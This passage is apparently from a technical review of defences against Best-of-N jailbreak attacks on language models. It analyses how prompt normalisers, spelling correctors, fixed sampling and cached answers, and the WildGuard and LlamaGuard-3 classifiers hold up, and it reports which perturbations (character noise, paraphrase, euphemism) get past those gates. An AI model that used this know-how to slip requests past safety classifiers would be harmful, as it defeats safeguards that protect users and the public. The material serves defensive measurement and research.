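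The fourth row assumes a normaliser that merges all capitals and all letter orders perfectly. ASCII noise is then the only difference between draws, and it looks like the weakest of the three changes. It alters an average of only 2.8 characters per draw, and it leaves about 5.5% of draws completely untouched. But 100 draws still give about 94 distinct prompts:

| Characters altered | Possible texts | Draws out of 100 | Distinct texts among them |
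|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 94 | 16.4 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 4,324 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 129,720 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 4 or more | 2.7 × 10^22 | 31.1 | 31.1 |

Most of the repeats are unaltered copies of the sentence. A draw with one altered character occasionally matches another, since there are only 94 ways to move one of 47 characters up or down. Repeats are very unlikely among draws with two or more altered characters because there are so many possibilities.

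An attacker could use less noise to keep the request easier to read, but this would help the defender. With a noise probability of 0.02 instead of 0.06, about 39% of draws would have no altered characters, and 100 draws would give about 56 distinct forms instead of 94.

### A spelling corrector that misses one error in twenty

Suppose the defender adds a spelling corrector that repairs each altered character independently with probability 95% and never damages a correct one. Each character is still wrong after correction with probability 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003. All 47 characters are right with probability 0.997^47, or about 87%. The other 13% of draws still differ from the clean form.

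Out of 100 draws, about 87 become the original sentence, 12 have one wrong character and one has more. The 87 clean copies count as one prompt and nearly all the others are different, so about 13 distinct prompts remain, down from 94. The attacker still has about a dozen misspelt versions to try.

The effective number of forms, 1.3 in this case, understates how many prompts the attacker has. The formula squares the probabilities, so one very common text dominates the result and the rare ones hardly count. But an attacker who needs only one success benefits from a rare form as much as from a common one, and can collect more forms by continuing to draw. There are 13 distinct forms in 100 draws, about 78 in 1,000, and about 183 in 10,000. The effective number is good for predicting when repeats will begin, but once most draws have merged, a defender should count the distinct forms directly.

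The result depends heavily on the 5% miss rate. With a miss rate of 1%, 2.8% of draws would not be restored to the clean form, and with a rate of 20%, the share would be 43%. To keep that share to 1%, the corrector could miss no more than about one in 280 altered characters.

Real correctors would find even 5% difficult, for several reasons:

- **Some errors are real words.** If the "d" in "dough" moves down one place, the word becomes "cough". The "s" in the middle of "rises" can become a "t", giving "rites", and the one at the end can become an "r", giving "riser". A corrector that looks only for unknown words will leave all three alone. They make up 3 of the 94 possible single changes, or about 3%, which uses up most of the 5% allowance.
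- **Some words have several errors.** In about 29% of draws, at least one word contains two or more altered letters. A corrector that fixed every word with one wrong letter but none with two would therefore leave 29% of draws off the clean form.
- **Spaces change too.** About 31% of draws alter at least one space. A space that moves up one place in the ASCII table becomes an exclamation mark, as in "bread!dough", and one that moves down becomes an invisible control character. A corrector that works on one word at a time first has to find where the words begin and end.

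A corrector that uses context would probably recognise "bread cough rises overnight" as a mistake.

Longer prompts are harder to normalise. In a 200-character request, noise alters 12 characters on average and leaves only about four draws in a million untouched. The same 95% corrector would fail to restore 45% of draws to the clean form, compared with 13% for the bread sentence. A defender who tests a normaliser on short prompts will therefore overestimate how well it merges variants of long ones.

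### Measuring the collapse rate

A defender does not need these assumptions to find out how well a normaliser merges prompts. It is enough to generate altered copies of some requests, run them through the normaliser, and count the distinct texts before and after. Zhang and colleagues define the collapse rate as

collapse rate = 1 − (distinct prompts after normalisation) / (distinct prompts before)

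A rate of 0% means the normaliser has merged no prompts, and a rate near 100% means nearly all prompts have become the same text. Measuring this rate requires no language model and no harmful answers.

In the bread example, undoing capitals and letter order gives a collapse rate of about 6% for 100 draws, and adding the 95% corrector raises it to 87%. For 10,000 draws, the rates are 27% and 98%. They are higher because a larger sample contains more repeats, not because the normaliser works better, and the attacker still ends up with more distinct prompts in total. A published collapse rate therefore means little without the number of draws.

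Zhang and colleagues ran their own normaliser, which also strips control characters and zero-width characters, on 100 altered copies of each request. All 100 were distinct before and after normalisation, a collapse rate of 0%.

The normaliser was working as intended. It turned "write A Persuasive" into "write a persuasive", for example. The paper also lists three altered versions of the word "article", which show what it left behind:

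| Altered word | After case folding | After sorting the inner letters |
|---|---|---|
| ARLtCie | arltcie | acilrte |
| aCLItRd | aclitrd | acilrtd |
| alRtiCe | alrtice | acilrte |

The last column shows the effect of adding a sorting layer, which Zhang and colleagues' normaliser does not include. Sorting would merge two of the three words, but the third would remain separate because noise has changed its final "e" to a "d".

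The calculation for the bread sentence predicts the same result, since case folding alone should leave 100 draws distinct almost every time. It also suggests that the normaliser was far from working. Even a perfect unscrambling layer would probably raise the collapse rate only to a few per cent, because most requests would still contain altered characters. A defender has to handle both letter order and noise very well before the number of distinct prompts falls much.

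### What the normaliser did to the attack

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether this normaliser alone made the attack less successful. The test was part of a larger set of experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and the three smaller open-weight models. They used the same 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each, for every combination of model, attack and defence they report. In the main experiments, the models ran at temperature 1.

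One language model, gpt-5-mini, graded all the answers on whether they carried out the harmful task. To check the grader, one of the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This check is only partly relevant because the 100 answers came from an earlier project that used different models and no repeated sampling. The researchers therefore ask readers to rely more on comparisons between conditions than on the absolute percentages.

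They calculated coverage from the stored answers. If k of the 100 answers to a request were harmful, the chance that a random selection of N answers includes at least one of them is

1 − C(100 − k, N) / C(100, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Coverage is the average of this chance over all requests. At N = 100 it is simply the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

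The team ran the normaliser without a classifier only on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | Normaliser only |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts per request | 100 | 100 |
| Per-attempt success rate | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Coverage at N = 10 | 49.6% | 55.9% |
| Coverage at N = 100 | 89% | 89% |
| Median number of attempts to a first success | 12.6 | 10.1 |

The last row covers only the requests that the attack broke at least once. The normaliser gave no protection at 100 attempts, and it seems to have helped attackers who make fewer attempts. The researchers had recorded a prediction that it would have almost no effect on this attack. That was right for coverage at 100 attempts, but the success rate for a single attempt rose by about a third.

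They attribute this to the random changes hurting the attacker as well as the defender. When a sentence is full of stray capitals and wrong letters, the target model sometimes can't work out what the request means, and the attempt fails. The normaliser tidies the text and so makes the instruction clearer, while the remaining misspellings still interfere with the model's refusals.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing both random capitals and ASCII noise. Removing the capitals is the more likely cause, because none of the normaliser's layers can restore a letter that ASCII noise has shifted. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that the normaliser neutralises only the capitals.

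Coverage at 100 attempts did not rise, because it counts a request as broken whether the attack succeeds once or fifty times. Suppose that cleaner text raises the number of harmful answers to a request from 5 in 100 attempts to 7. The chance of at least one success in ten of those attempts rises from 42% to 53%, but across all 100 success is certain in both cases. Coverage could rise only if the normaliser made the attack work on some of the 11% of requests on which every attempt had failed, and on balance it did not.

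The rise from 11.3% to 15.0% is weaker evidence than the collapse rate. The researchers' 95% intervals overlap (8.5% to 14.5% without the normaliser, 11.6% to 18.6% with it), although a direct comparison of the same requests under both conditions would be more precise. The direction of the change also depends on the grader. When Zhang and colleagues had the classifier WildGuard assess the same answers, the per-attempt success rate fell with the normaliser, from 22.4% to 19.0%, and coverage fell from 100% to 96%.

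The team does not use WildGuard's verdicts for its main results because the classifier may label an answer harmful merely for repeating a harmful request. This could explain why the two graders' results differ in direction. A model that receives a badly garbled message may begin by writing out its interpretation, and cleaner text would make this less necessary. Hughes and colleagues found that restated requests were a common source of false alarms with their own grader. If so, gpt-5-mini's figures are more reliable, but the claim that the normaliser helps the attacker rests on one small model and one grader. Results from both graders support the weaker claim that it offers little or no protection against 100 attempts.

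### Which kinds of change matter most

Some differences between prompts affect a model more than others, so the number of distinct prompts does not determine how well an attack works. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) compared several kinds of random change on 17 models, using 25 altered copies of each prompt. Some changes inserted a string of random characters without altering the request, and others altered individual characters within it.

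Changes to individual characters were generally more effective, sometimes by a factor of about two or more. The number of possible texts can't explain this. A string of five random lower-case letters has almost 12 million equally likely forms, so 25 copies of a prompt, each with its own random string, would nearly always be distinct. ASCII noise gives the bread sentence only 305 effective forms.

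*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* suggests tokenisation, the step that divides a text into tokens, as the explanation. A common word such as "bread" is often a single token, while a misspelling such as "brfad" may become several unfamiliar fragments. Changing characters inside a request therefore changes how the model receives the request's own words, whereas an inserted string adds tokens but leaves most of the original ones intact. If safety training has taught a model to refuse requests in their usual tokens, breaking up those tokens could weaken the refusal. This remains a hypothesis, and a model might also fail to refuse misspelt requests because its safety training contained few of them.

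The finding makes letter-level layers more valuable to a defender than the collapse rate alone would suggest. A layer that deleted random strings would merge many prompts, but it would remove the less effective kind of change. A spelling corrector merges prompts and also restores words to a form the model has learned to recognise. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* proposes typo correction as a possible defence but does not test it.

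Correcting some of the errors could be worse than correcting none. Zhang and colleagues' normaliser made prompts easier to read without restoring their spelling, and by their main grader's count each attempt became more likely to succeed. A corrector that fixes most of the misspelt words in a request but misses a few might have a similar effect. In the bread example, the draws that it fails to clean completely are 13% of all draws and nearly all of the distinct prompts that the attacker has left.

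## What repeated attempts achieve once prompts are merged

A normaliser that turned every altered copy of a request into the same text would limit how many different texts an attacker could try. The attacker could still send that text repeatedly and, at temperature 1, get a new answer each time.

### Different prompts and repeated answers

*Escaping Alignment* treats these as two separate budgets. The attacker makes N altered copies of a request and collects M answers to each, so ordinary Best-of-N has M = 1. Let p be the chance that one answer to a particular copy is harmful. All M answers to that copy are harmless with probability (1 − p)^M. The attack fails only if this happens for all N copies, so

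chance of success on one request = 1 − [average of (1 − p)^M over copies]^N

Averaging this chance over all requests gives coverage.

Now suppose that only K forms of the request survive normalisation. If form k draws a harmful answer with probability p_k, and M_k of the attacker's prompts turn into it, then multiplying the chances of failure gives

chance of success on one request = 1 − ∏ (1 − p_k)^(M_k)

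where ∏ means the product over all K forms. The M_k add up to the total number of attempts, and the formula assumes that the model draws each answer independently.

Suppose three surviving forms have success rates of 0%, 0.5% and 2%, and an attacker's 100 prompts split 80, 15 and 5 among them. The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 16%. If the attacker sends 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, it rises to 83%, although the model receives no new text. The normaliser caps K but not M_k, so as long as one form has a success rate above zero, enough repetition will eventually produce a harmful answer.

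### Why merging helps even if the average success rate stays the same

Suppose that 2% of a request's possible forms draw a harmful answer half the time, and the other 98% never do. The average success rate is 1%, so an attacker who tries 100 forms picked at random succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If a normaliser instead converts every form to a single one picked at random from the same pool, the average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of a breach in 100 attempts falls to about 2%, because the attacker will almost certainly succeed if that form is one of the vulnerable 2% and can never succeed otherwise.

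The next table shows what happens in between, with 100 attempts spread evenly over forms picked at random.

| Surviving forms | Answers to each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 50 | 2 | 53% |
| 20 | 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 5 | 20 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 2% |

The general reason is that (1 − p)^M is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph bends upwards. The average of a convex function is never lower than its value at the average, so

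average of (1 − p)^M ≥ (1 − average p)^M

The left side is the chance that M answers to one randomly chosen form are all harmless. The right side is the chance that they are all harmless when each answer comes from a newly chosen form. *Escaping Alignment* derives this inequality for any request and any M, and shows that the gap grows with the variance of p. If p is the same for every form, the two sides are equal and merging gains nothing. The paper concludes that an attacker should always use a new prompt if it costs the same as a repeated answer. A normaliser that merges prompts well removes that option.

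The benefit therefore depends on how much the forms of a request differ. One of the paper's experiments measured this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, using changes much like those in Best-of-N. It made 100 altered copies of each of 100 requests, collected 200 answers to every copy, and fitted a distribution of success rates across the copies of each request. The average fitted values describe a request whose copies succeed 1.5% of the time overall, but very unevenly. From those values one can calculate what would happen if a normaliser replaced all the copies with one of them, picked at random:

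| Attempts | A fresh copy each time | The same copy each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 11% |
| 100 | 78% | 33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |

Merging prompts cuts the attacker's chance of success at 100 attempts by more than half, to one in three, which is still far above the 2% in the invented example. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the success rates behind them are probably too high because the classifier that graded the answers was lenient. In a human check of another run on the same model, only 14% of the answers it had flagged were harmful.

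### One weak form is weak for everyone

A real normaliser follows a fixed rule instead of picking a form at random, so every user who sends any version of a request gets the same normal form. In the invented example, a 2% chance of a breach means that about two requests in a hundred have a weak normal form. Anyone can get a harmful answer to those two with a few tries, even by typing the request in plain English. Without the normaliser, an attacker would have had to find a weak form by luck. An attacker can no longer get a harmful answer to the other 98, however many copies they send.

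This concentration of risk also makes testing easier. Before release, a developer can send the normal form of a known harmful request several hundred times and retrain the model if any answer is harmful, whereas they couldn't check trillions of spellings. Such tests cover only the requests the developer thought of.

The safest normal form is probably an ordinary, correctly spelled sentence, because developers mostly use such text to train models to refuse. A normaliser that passed on letter-sorted keys such as "kcehitn" would merge shuffled copies just as well but give the model text it has rarely seen. The half-cleaned prompts that Zhang and colleagues produced are also a doubtful choice, since the cleaning may have made each attempt more likely to succeed.

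Another of their experiments shows how much an unusual format can help an attacker, even with only one text per request. They wrote each of 100 requests in one fixed format that models handle badly, and sent each resulting prompt 100 times with no defence in place. On four open-weight models, this broke between 95 and 98 of the requests at temperature 1, and between 74 and 86 at temperature 0.

### Resending the plain request

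If a normaliser restored every altered copy to the original sentence, the attacker could only resend the plain request. Experiments that send the plain request repeatedly therefore estimate the best result merging alone could achieve.

Hughes and colleagues collected 500 answers to each of their 159 requests at temperature 1, without augmentation. They report how many times higher coverage was with Best-of-N, so dividing the Best-of-N coverage by that factor gives the approximate coverage for plain requests.

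| Target model | Best-of-N, 500 attempts | Plain request, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | about 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | about 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | about 2.5% |

(The paper's text gives the GPT-4o and Claude figures the other way round. Its cost table has 66.0% for GPT-4o and 56.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 500 attempts, so the text has probably swapped the names.)

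Perfect merging would have removed nearly all of the attack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but much less of it on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues sent the Llama model each plain request 100 times at temperature 1 and succeeded on 52 of 100 requests, compared with 89 when they used character changes. Even a perfect normaliser would therefore have left more than half of the requests open to an attacker with 100 tries.

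The two papers used different graders and sets of requests, so the exact gap between 2.5% and 52% means little. But the small Llama model evidently gives harmful answers to many plain requests occasionally, and sanitising the input cannot prevent that. Merging protects best when the target model already refuses the plain request almost every time.

These floors apply only to the stated number of attempts and would rise with more. They were measured on requests with normal capitalisation. Neither paper tested repeated attempts with the lower-case version that case folding would produce, which a model may refuse more or less often.

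When Hughes and colleagues repeated their 500-answer test at temperature 0, however, coverage hardly rose after the first answer on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Claude 3 Opus, no plain request succeeded.

### How often a successful prompt works again

Hughes and colleagues also took altered prompts that had drawn a harmful answer and sent each of them 100 more times. The table shows the average share of harmful answers.

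| Target model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

(These rows average about 29% and 33%. The caption in the paper gives 32% and 47%.)

The researchers see these rates as a sign that the attack exploits randomness and doesn't find reliable jailbreaks. For a defender who merges prompts, the more useful comparison is with the success rate of a fresh copy. If all copies of a request were equally weak, resending a successful one would work no more often than trying a new one. In general, the chance that a copy which has succeeded once will succeed again is

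average of p² / average of p

This is 50% in the invented example, compared with 1% for a fresh copy. With the values fitted to Qwen2.5-3B, it is about 9%, compared with 1.5%.

The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 46%. Nearly half of the requests that eventually broke that model needed more than 100 attempts, so a fresh copy of one of these requests probably succeeded about 1% of the time or less. A few copies must therefore have been far more likely to succeed than the rest, and merging helps most in that situation.

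At temperature 0, most of the resent prompts succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. Many that had worked at temperature 1 failed, presumably because the model's most likely response was a refusal and the attacker had been lucky to get a different one.

### Temperature zero, fixed seeds and stored answers

To stop an attacker from gaining by repetition, a defender has to make the model give the same answer whenever it receives the same normal form. Each form then counts once, however often the attacker sends it. If a single form has a 1% success rate, the attacker's chance with that form stays at 1%. The effects described here are derived from the formula, because Hughes and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did not test fixed answers with a normaliser that merges Best-of-N prompts.

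Setting the temperature to zero is the simplest way to make a model give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. On its own this does little against Best-of-N, because the attacker can keep making altered versions of the prompt, but merging turns those versions back into one prompt, which gets one answer.

A service that wants some variety could lower the temperature without going to zero. *Escaping Alignment* gives a formula for a form's success rate at temperature T, based on its rate at temperature 1:

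p(T) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T)) · p(1)^(1/T)

Here α is the part of a request's resistance that does not change with temperature, and it averaged 1.81 for Qwen2.5-3B. At that value, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers a success rate of 1% to about 0.06%, but a rate of 10% only to about 6%. With 100 tries, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would fall from 63% to 6% in the first case, but would remain close to 100% in the second. Lowering the temperature therefore helps most with normal forms that the model already refuses firmly.

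The paper tested the formula on 100 requests at four temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. The formula can't hold down to temperature 0, where it would imply that practically every form is safe, because Best-of-N kept most of its success at that temperature in the original experiments.

A computer produces its random choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. A service could calculate the seed from the prompt's normal form and a secret key. Answers to different questions would then vary as they do at temperature 1, but repeating a question would repeat the answer. Users must not be able to set the seed or the temperature, since changing either would produce a new answer.

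Neither method makes the output perfectly repeatable, because servers process prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

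Hughes and colleagues saw outputs vary at temperature 0 on commercial services, which they attribute to rounding and to work being split across several machines. This variation gives an attacker extra chances mainly when the model is close to a tie between refusing and complying. Success rates for plain requests stayed flat over repeated attempts at temperature 0, which suggests that such near-ties were rare on most of the models they tested, with Gemini 1.5 Pro a possible exception.

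**Stored answers.** A service can avoid serving noise by saving the first answer to each normal form and returning it to everyone who later sends the same form. The model runs only once per form, so there is nothing left to vary. In practice this arrangement has several weak points:

- The stored answer has to depend on everything that the model reads, including earlier messages in the conversation. An attacker can change those messages to get a new answer.
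- If many copies arrive before the service has saved the first answer, the model may answer each of them separately. The service has to make the later ones wait.
- Every time an entry expires, or the developer updates the model, the attacker gets another draw.
- If the first answer happens to be harmful, the service will hand it to everyone until someone removes it.

Ordinary users would also be unable to get a different poem or a second explanation. A narrower scheme would store only refusals. Once the model had refused a normal form, the service would repeat the refusal without running the model again, while all other requests would get fresh answers. An attacker with only one normal form, which has a 1% success rate, would have to succeed on the first try.

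The drawback is that mistaken refusals would become permanent too. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless question once in a thousand times, then after a thousand people have asked it, there is a 63% chance that the service is refusing it to everyone. A malicious user could cause this by asking the same harmless question repeatedly. A normaliser that merges different questions, such as one about "causal" and one about "casual" relationships, would spread the refusal to both.

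### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

For a single request with average success rate q, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − q)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Coverage over a whole test set grows more slowly because the attack succeeds on the easy requests early and the hard ones remain, so each further attempt achieves less. The competing scaling laws for Best-of-N amount to different assumptions about how q varies between requests.

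Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law with a fixed exponent, but their results hint that this is too simple. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack ended with high coverage, and the GPT-4o data bent away from the fitted line in the attacker's favour. Part of the error came from treating any request that had survived 1,000 attempts as unbreakable. When the researchers gave those requests a small chance of success instead, the forecast error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the forecasts for the two Gemini models became too high.

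**The Beta model.** Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a power law from an explicit assumption. They suppose that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. (This α is unrelated to the one in the temperature formula.) If attempts on each request are independent, then for large N

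coverage ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α depends on how many requests have success rates near zero. The smaller it is, the more very hard requests there are and the more slowly coverage grows. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that the team used in a simulation, coverage is about 73% at 100 attempts, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by about 2.5.

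Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted coverage at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Both figures are from the abstract; the introduction gives the smaller error as 1.25.) They also found that a good single-attempt success rate can be misleading. On GPT-4.1-mini, random augmentation started behind a rival attack, ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

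*Escaping Alignment* assumes instead that the logarithm of the success rate follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than in the Beta model, and the exponent increases with N. The table shows the exponent at different points on the curve for Qwen2.5-7B, with a strict grader.

| Attempts | Measured exponent | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
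| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

If the exponent stayed at 0.24, a tenfold increase in attempts would divide the share of unbroken requests by 1.7, but at 0.65 the same increase divides it by 4.5. A defender who extrapolates a fixed power law from a short test will therefore underestimate how many requests a patient attacker can break.

The paper fitted all three models to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen language models and compared their predictions up to 10,000 attempts. Its own model's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of at most about 1.2. The Beta model's were off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, and the power law's by 1.4 to 20. Most of this evidence comes from adding noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the language model, not from misspelling prompts, although a smaller run with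 misspellings also fitted the theory.

*Escaping Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, reports that growth changes from a power law to an exponential at large N, and attributes this to the limited size of test sets. Once only the hardest request in the set remains unbroken, the curve follows that request, and a single request always behaves exponentially.

In its data for 400 requests on Qwen2.5-3B, the crossover came after about 100 attempts with the lenient grader and would have come after more than 10,000 with the strict one. It came earlier when the analysis used smaller subsets of the requests. The human check casts further doubt on the early crossover, because only 2 of the 97 answers to the 20 hardest requests that were flagged by the lenient grader alone were harmful. The last part of the lenient grader's curve therefore mostly reflects grading mistakes.

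All these curves describe attacks on unmerged prompts. If a normaliser reduces the prompts to a limited number of forms, the curves change in a way that depends on whether the model samples a new answer each time it receives the same form.

If it does, then a finite K puts no ceiling on coverage. An attacker who alters prompts at random hits form k with some fixed probability w_k, so every attempt on the request succeeds with probability

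q = Σ w_k p_k

and the chance of total failure is still (1 − q)^N. Merging only changes how q varies between requests. With many forms, strong and weak ones average out within each request. With few, q depends on which forms happen to survive, so it will be high for some requests and close to zero for many others. This has a different consequence for each law:

- The power law should have a smaller exponent, so a curve fitted to unmerged prompts would overestimate the attack.
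- The Beta model should have a smaller α. If the model never gives a harmful answer to some normal forms, coverage will also level off below 100%, which a plain Beta distribution doesn't allow.
- The exponent in *Escaping Alignment* should rise more slowly, because it is roughly log N divided by the variance of the bell curve, and that variance is now larger.
- The crossover should move to larger N, because the hardest request in the test set will usually have become harder.

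A defender would have to refit any of these laws on normalised prompts, and the fit may be poor. Zhang and colleagues fitted a version of the Beta model that allows for unbreakable requests to data from an attack that used one fixed prompt per request against a defended Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave 55% coverage at 100 attempts, but the data showed 67%. They found that some requests broke on nearly every attempt while many others broke only rarely, and a single Beta curve could not represent both groups.

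When the system stores one answer per form, coverage depends on how many distinct forms the attacker has reached. One example is the bread sentence with its spelling corrector, which misses one error in twenty. The next table assumes that each form has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer.

| Prompts sent | Distinct forms | Chance of success, fresh answers | Chance of success, stored answers |
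|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 63% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 78 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 183 | over 99.9% | 84% |

Storing answers makes the attack far slower but does not stop it, because the corrector keeps letting new misspellings through. If the normaliser really left only 13 forms, the chance of success would stay at 12% however many prompts the attacker sent.

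## Normalisation in front of a safety classifier

A gate can stop a prompt that the target model might have answered. It also changes what an attacker gains from retrying the same text, because most gates return the same verdict every time, while the target model at temperature 1 may respond differently each time.

### One verdict for each distinct text

LlamaGuard-3-8B is a language model that Meta adapted to write "safe" or "unsafe" after reading a prompt or an answer. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes using the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score and comparing it with a threshold. The model calculates this probability before it picks any token, so the score for a given input varies only by small rounding differences.

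Zhang and colleagues measured how closely two gates follow this pattern. For each of 100 requests, they sent one fixed prompt 100 times through their normaliser and then WildGuard. WildGuard passed 60.0% of the attempts, and these came from exactly 60 requests, so nearly every prompt got the same verdict each time. LlamaGuard-3, without a normaliser, passed 10 of the prompts every time, blocked 86 every time, and gave mixed verdicts on only 4.

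A probe is an attempt that gets the attacker a new decision from the gate. Resending a blocked prompt does not count as another probe, and neither does changing something the classifier ignores. Suppose a chatbot's gate blocks any prompt containing the word "bread", regardless of capitalisation. An attacker who tries "BREAD", "bREad" and "breaD" has used one probe. "Baerd" is a second probe, and it gets through.

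The formula for surviving forms needs only a small change to include a gate. Let g_k be 1 if the gate passes form k and 0 if it blocks it. Then

chance of success on one request = 1 − ∏ (1 − g_k p_k)^(M_k)

Repeating a normalised form helps the attacker only if the classifier lets that form through, in which case it works as well as it did without the classifier. If the form is blocked, increasing M_k achieves nothing. A normaliser that merges every copy of a request into one form therefore gives the attacker only one chance to get past the classifier, which blocks either all the copies or none.

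Over a whole set of requests, coverage splits into two factors:

coverage = admission × conversion

Admission is the share of requests for which the gate passes at least one attempt. Conversion is the share of admitted requests to which the target model gives at least one harmful answer. A defender can measure admission from the gate's verdicts, without running the target model or grading answers.

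### Two gates against character changes

The Allen Institute for AI trained WildGuard on about 87,000 examples, including plain requests and versions disguised with jailbreak tactics from real conversations (Rao, Han and colleagues, *WildGuard*, 2024). In the paper's tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

Normalisation helped much less against Best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 altered copies of each of 100 requests both through their normaliser followed by WildGuard and through LlamaGuard-3 alone.

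| | Normaliser and WildGuard | LlamaGuard-3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts passed | 44.7% | 2.6% |
| Requests admitted, out of 100 | 93 | 53 |
| Requests broken on Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 16 |
| Requests broken on Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 13 |
| Requests broken on Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 11 |

LlamaGuard-3 stopped more than 97% of attempts but still let over half of the requests through at least once. If every attempt had the same 2.6% chance of passing, about 93 requests would have got through, so LlamaGuard-3 must have been far more reliable on some requests than on others. The normaliser merged none of the copies, so it did little to help WildGuard.

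Admission did not depend on the target model, because the classifier screens each request before the target model receives it. The share of admitted requests that ended in a harmful answer varied widely between target models. With WildGuard as the classifier, it was 84% on Llama-3.1-8B and 37% on Gemma-2-9B.

Conversion also depends on how many attempts get through, because even a target model that refuses nearly every altered prompt is more likely to give a harmful answer the more of them it receives. An admitted request reached the target model about 48 times on average behind WildGuard, but about five times behind LlamaGuard-3, and most often once. This helps explain why only 16 of the 53 requests that LlamaGuard-3 admitted ended in a harmful answer on Llama-3.1-8B.

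About 14% of the attempts that got past WildGuard drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 15% of all normalised prompts without a gate. WildGuard reduced the number of attempts that reached the model, but it did little to filter out the ones most likely to work.

### Why counting distinct strings is not enough

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the character changes with paraphrases. A language model reworded each request 100 times, independently and at temperature 1. The median request had 100 distinct versions, the same as with character changes, and no request had fewer than 88. If the number of distinct strings determined how many requests got past a gate, the two attacks should have done about equally well.

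| Gate | Kind of change | Attempts passed | Requests admitted | Requests broken on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Characters | 44.7% | 93 | 78 |
| Normaliser and WildGuard | Paraphrases | 10.6% | 67 | 26 |
| LlamaGuard-3 alone | Characters | 2.6% | 53 | 16 |
| LlamaGuard-3 alone | Paraphrases | 30.6% | 86 | 52 |

LlamaGuard-3 was stricter against misspellings, and WildGuard was stricter against paraphrases. The researchers had predicted that paraphrases would get more requests past both classifiers, but this held only for LlamaGuard-3. They conclude that an attempt counts as a probe only if it varies a feature that the classifier is sensitive to, so a thousand new strings may include very few probes of one classifier and hundreds of another.

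They also infer that WildGuard handles changes of wording better than changes of spelling, and that the reverse is true of LlamaGuard-3. Only WildGuard had a normaliser in front of it, so the comparison between classifiers is less controlled than the comparison between attacks on the same classifier. The normaliser removed random capitals that might have made some of the misspelt prompts that passed WildGuard look more suspicious.

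*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) reports a similar weakness in LlamaGuard-3, one of 15 classifiers tested on 100 plainly unsafe prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed one prompt in normal spelling. With a typo in each keyword, it missed between 6 and 13, depending on the kind of typo. An attacker who tried all five kinds on each prompt would have got 20 past it. Hand-written versions that replaced direct language with euphemism got 32 past it with one attempt each.

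Bassani and Sanchez suggest that input sanitisation could help with typos, and their results for safe prompts suggest it could benefit ordinary users too. IBM's Granite Guardian classifiers caught almost all the misspelt unsafe prompts, but partly because misspelling itself made them more likely to flag a prompt. Granite Guardian 3 2B was the worst affected. It wrongly flagged 3 of 100 safe prompts in normal spelling and between 40 and 62 when the keywords contained typos. A good spelling corrector in front of such a classifier could prevent many of these false alarms.

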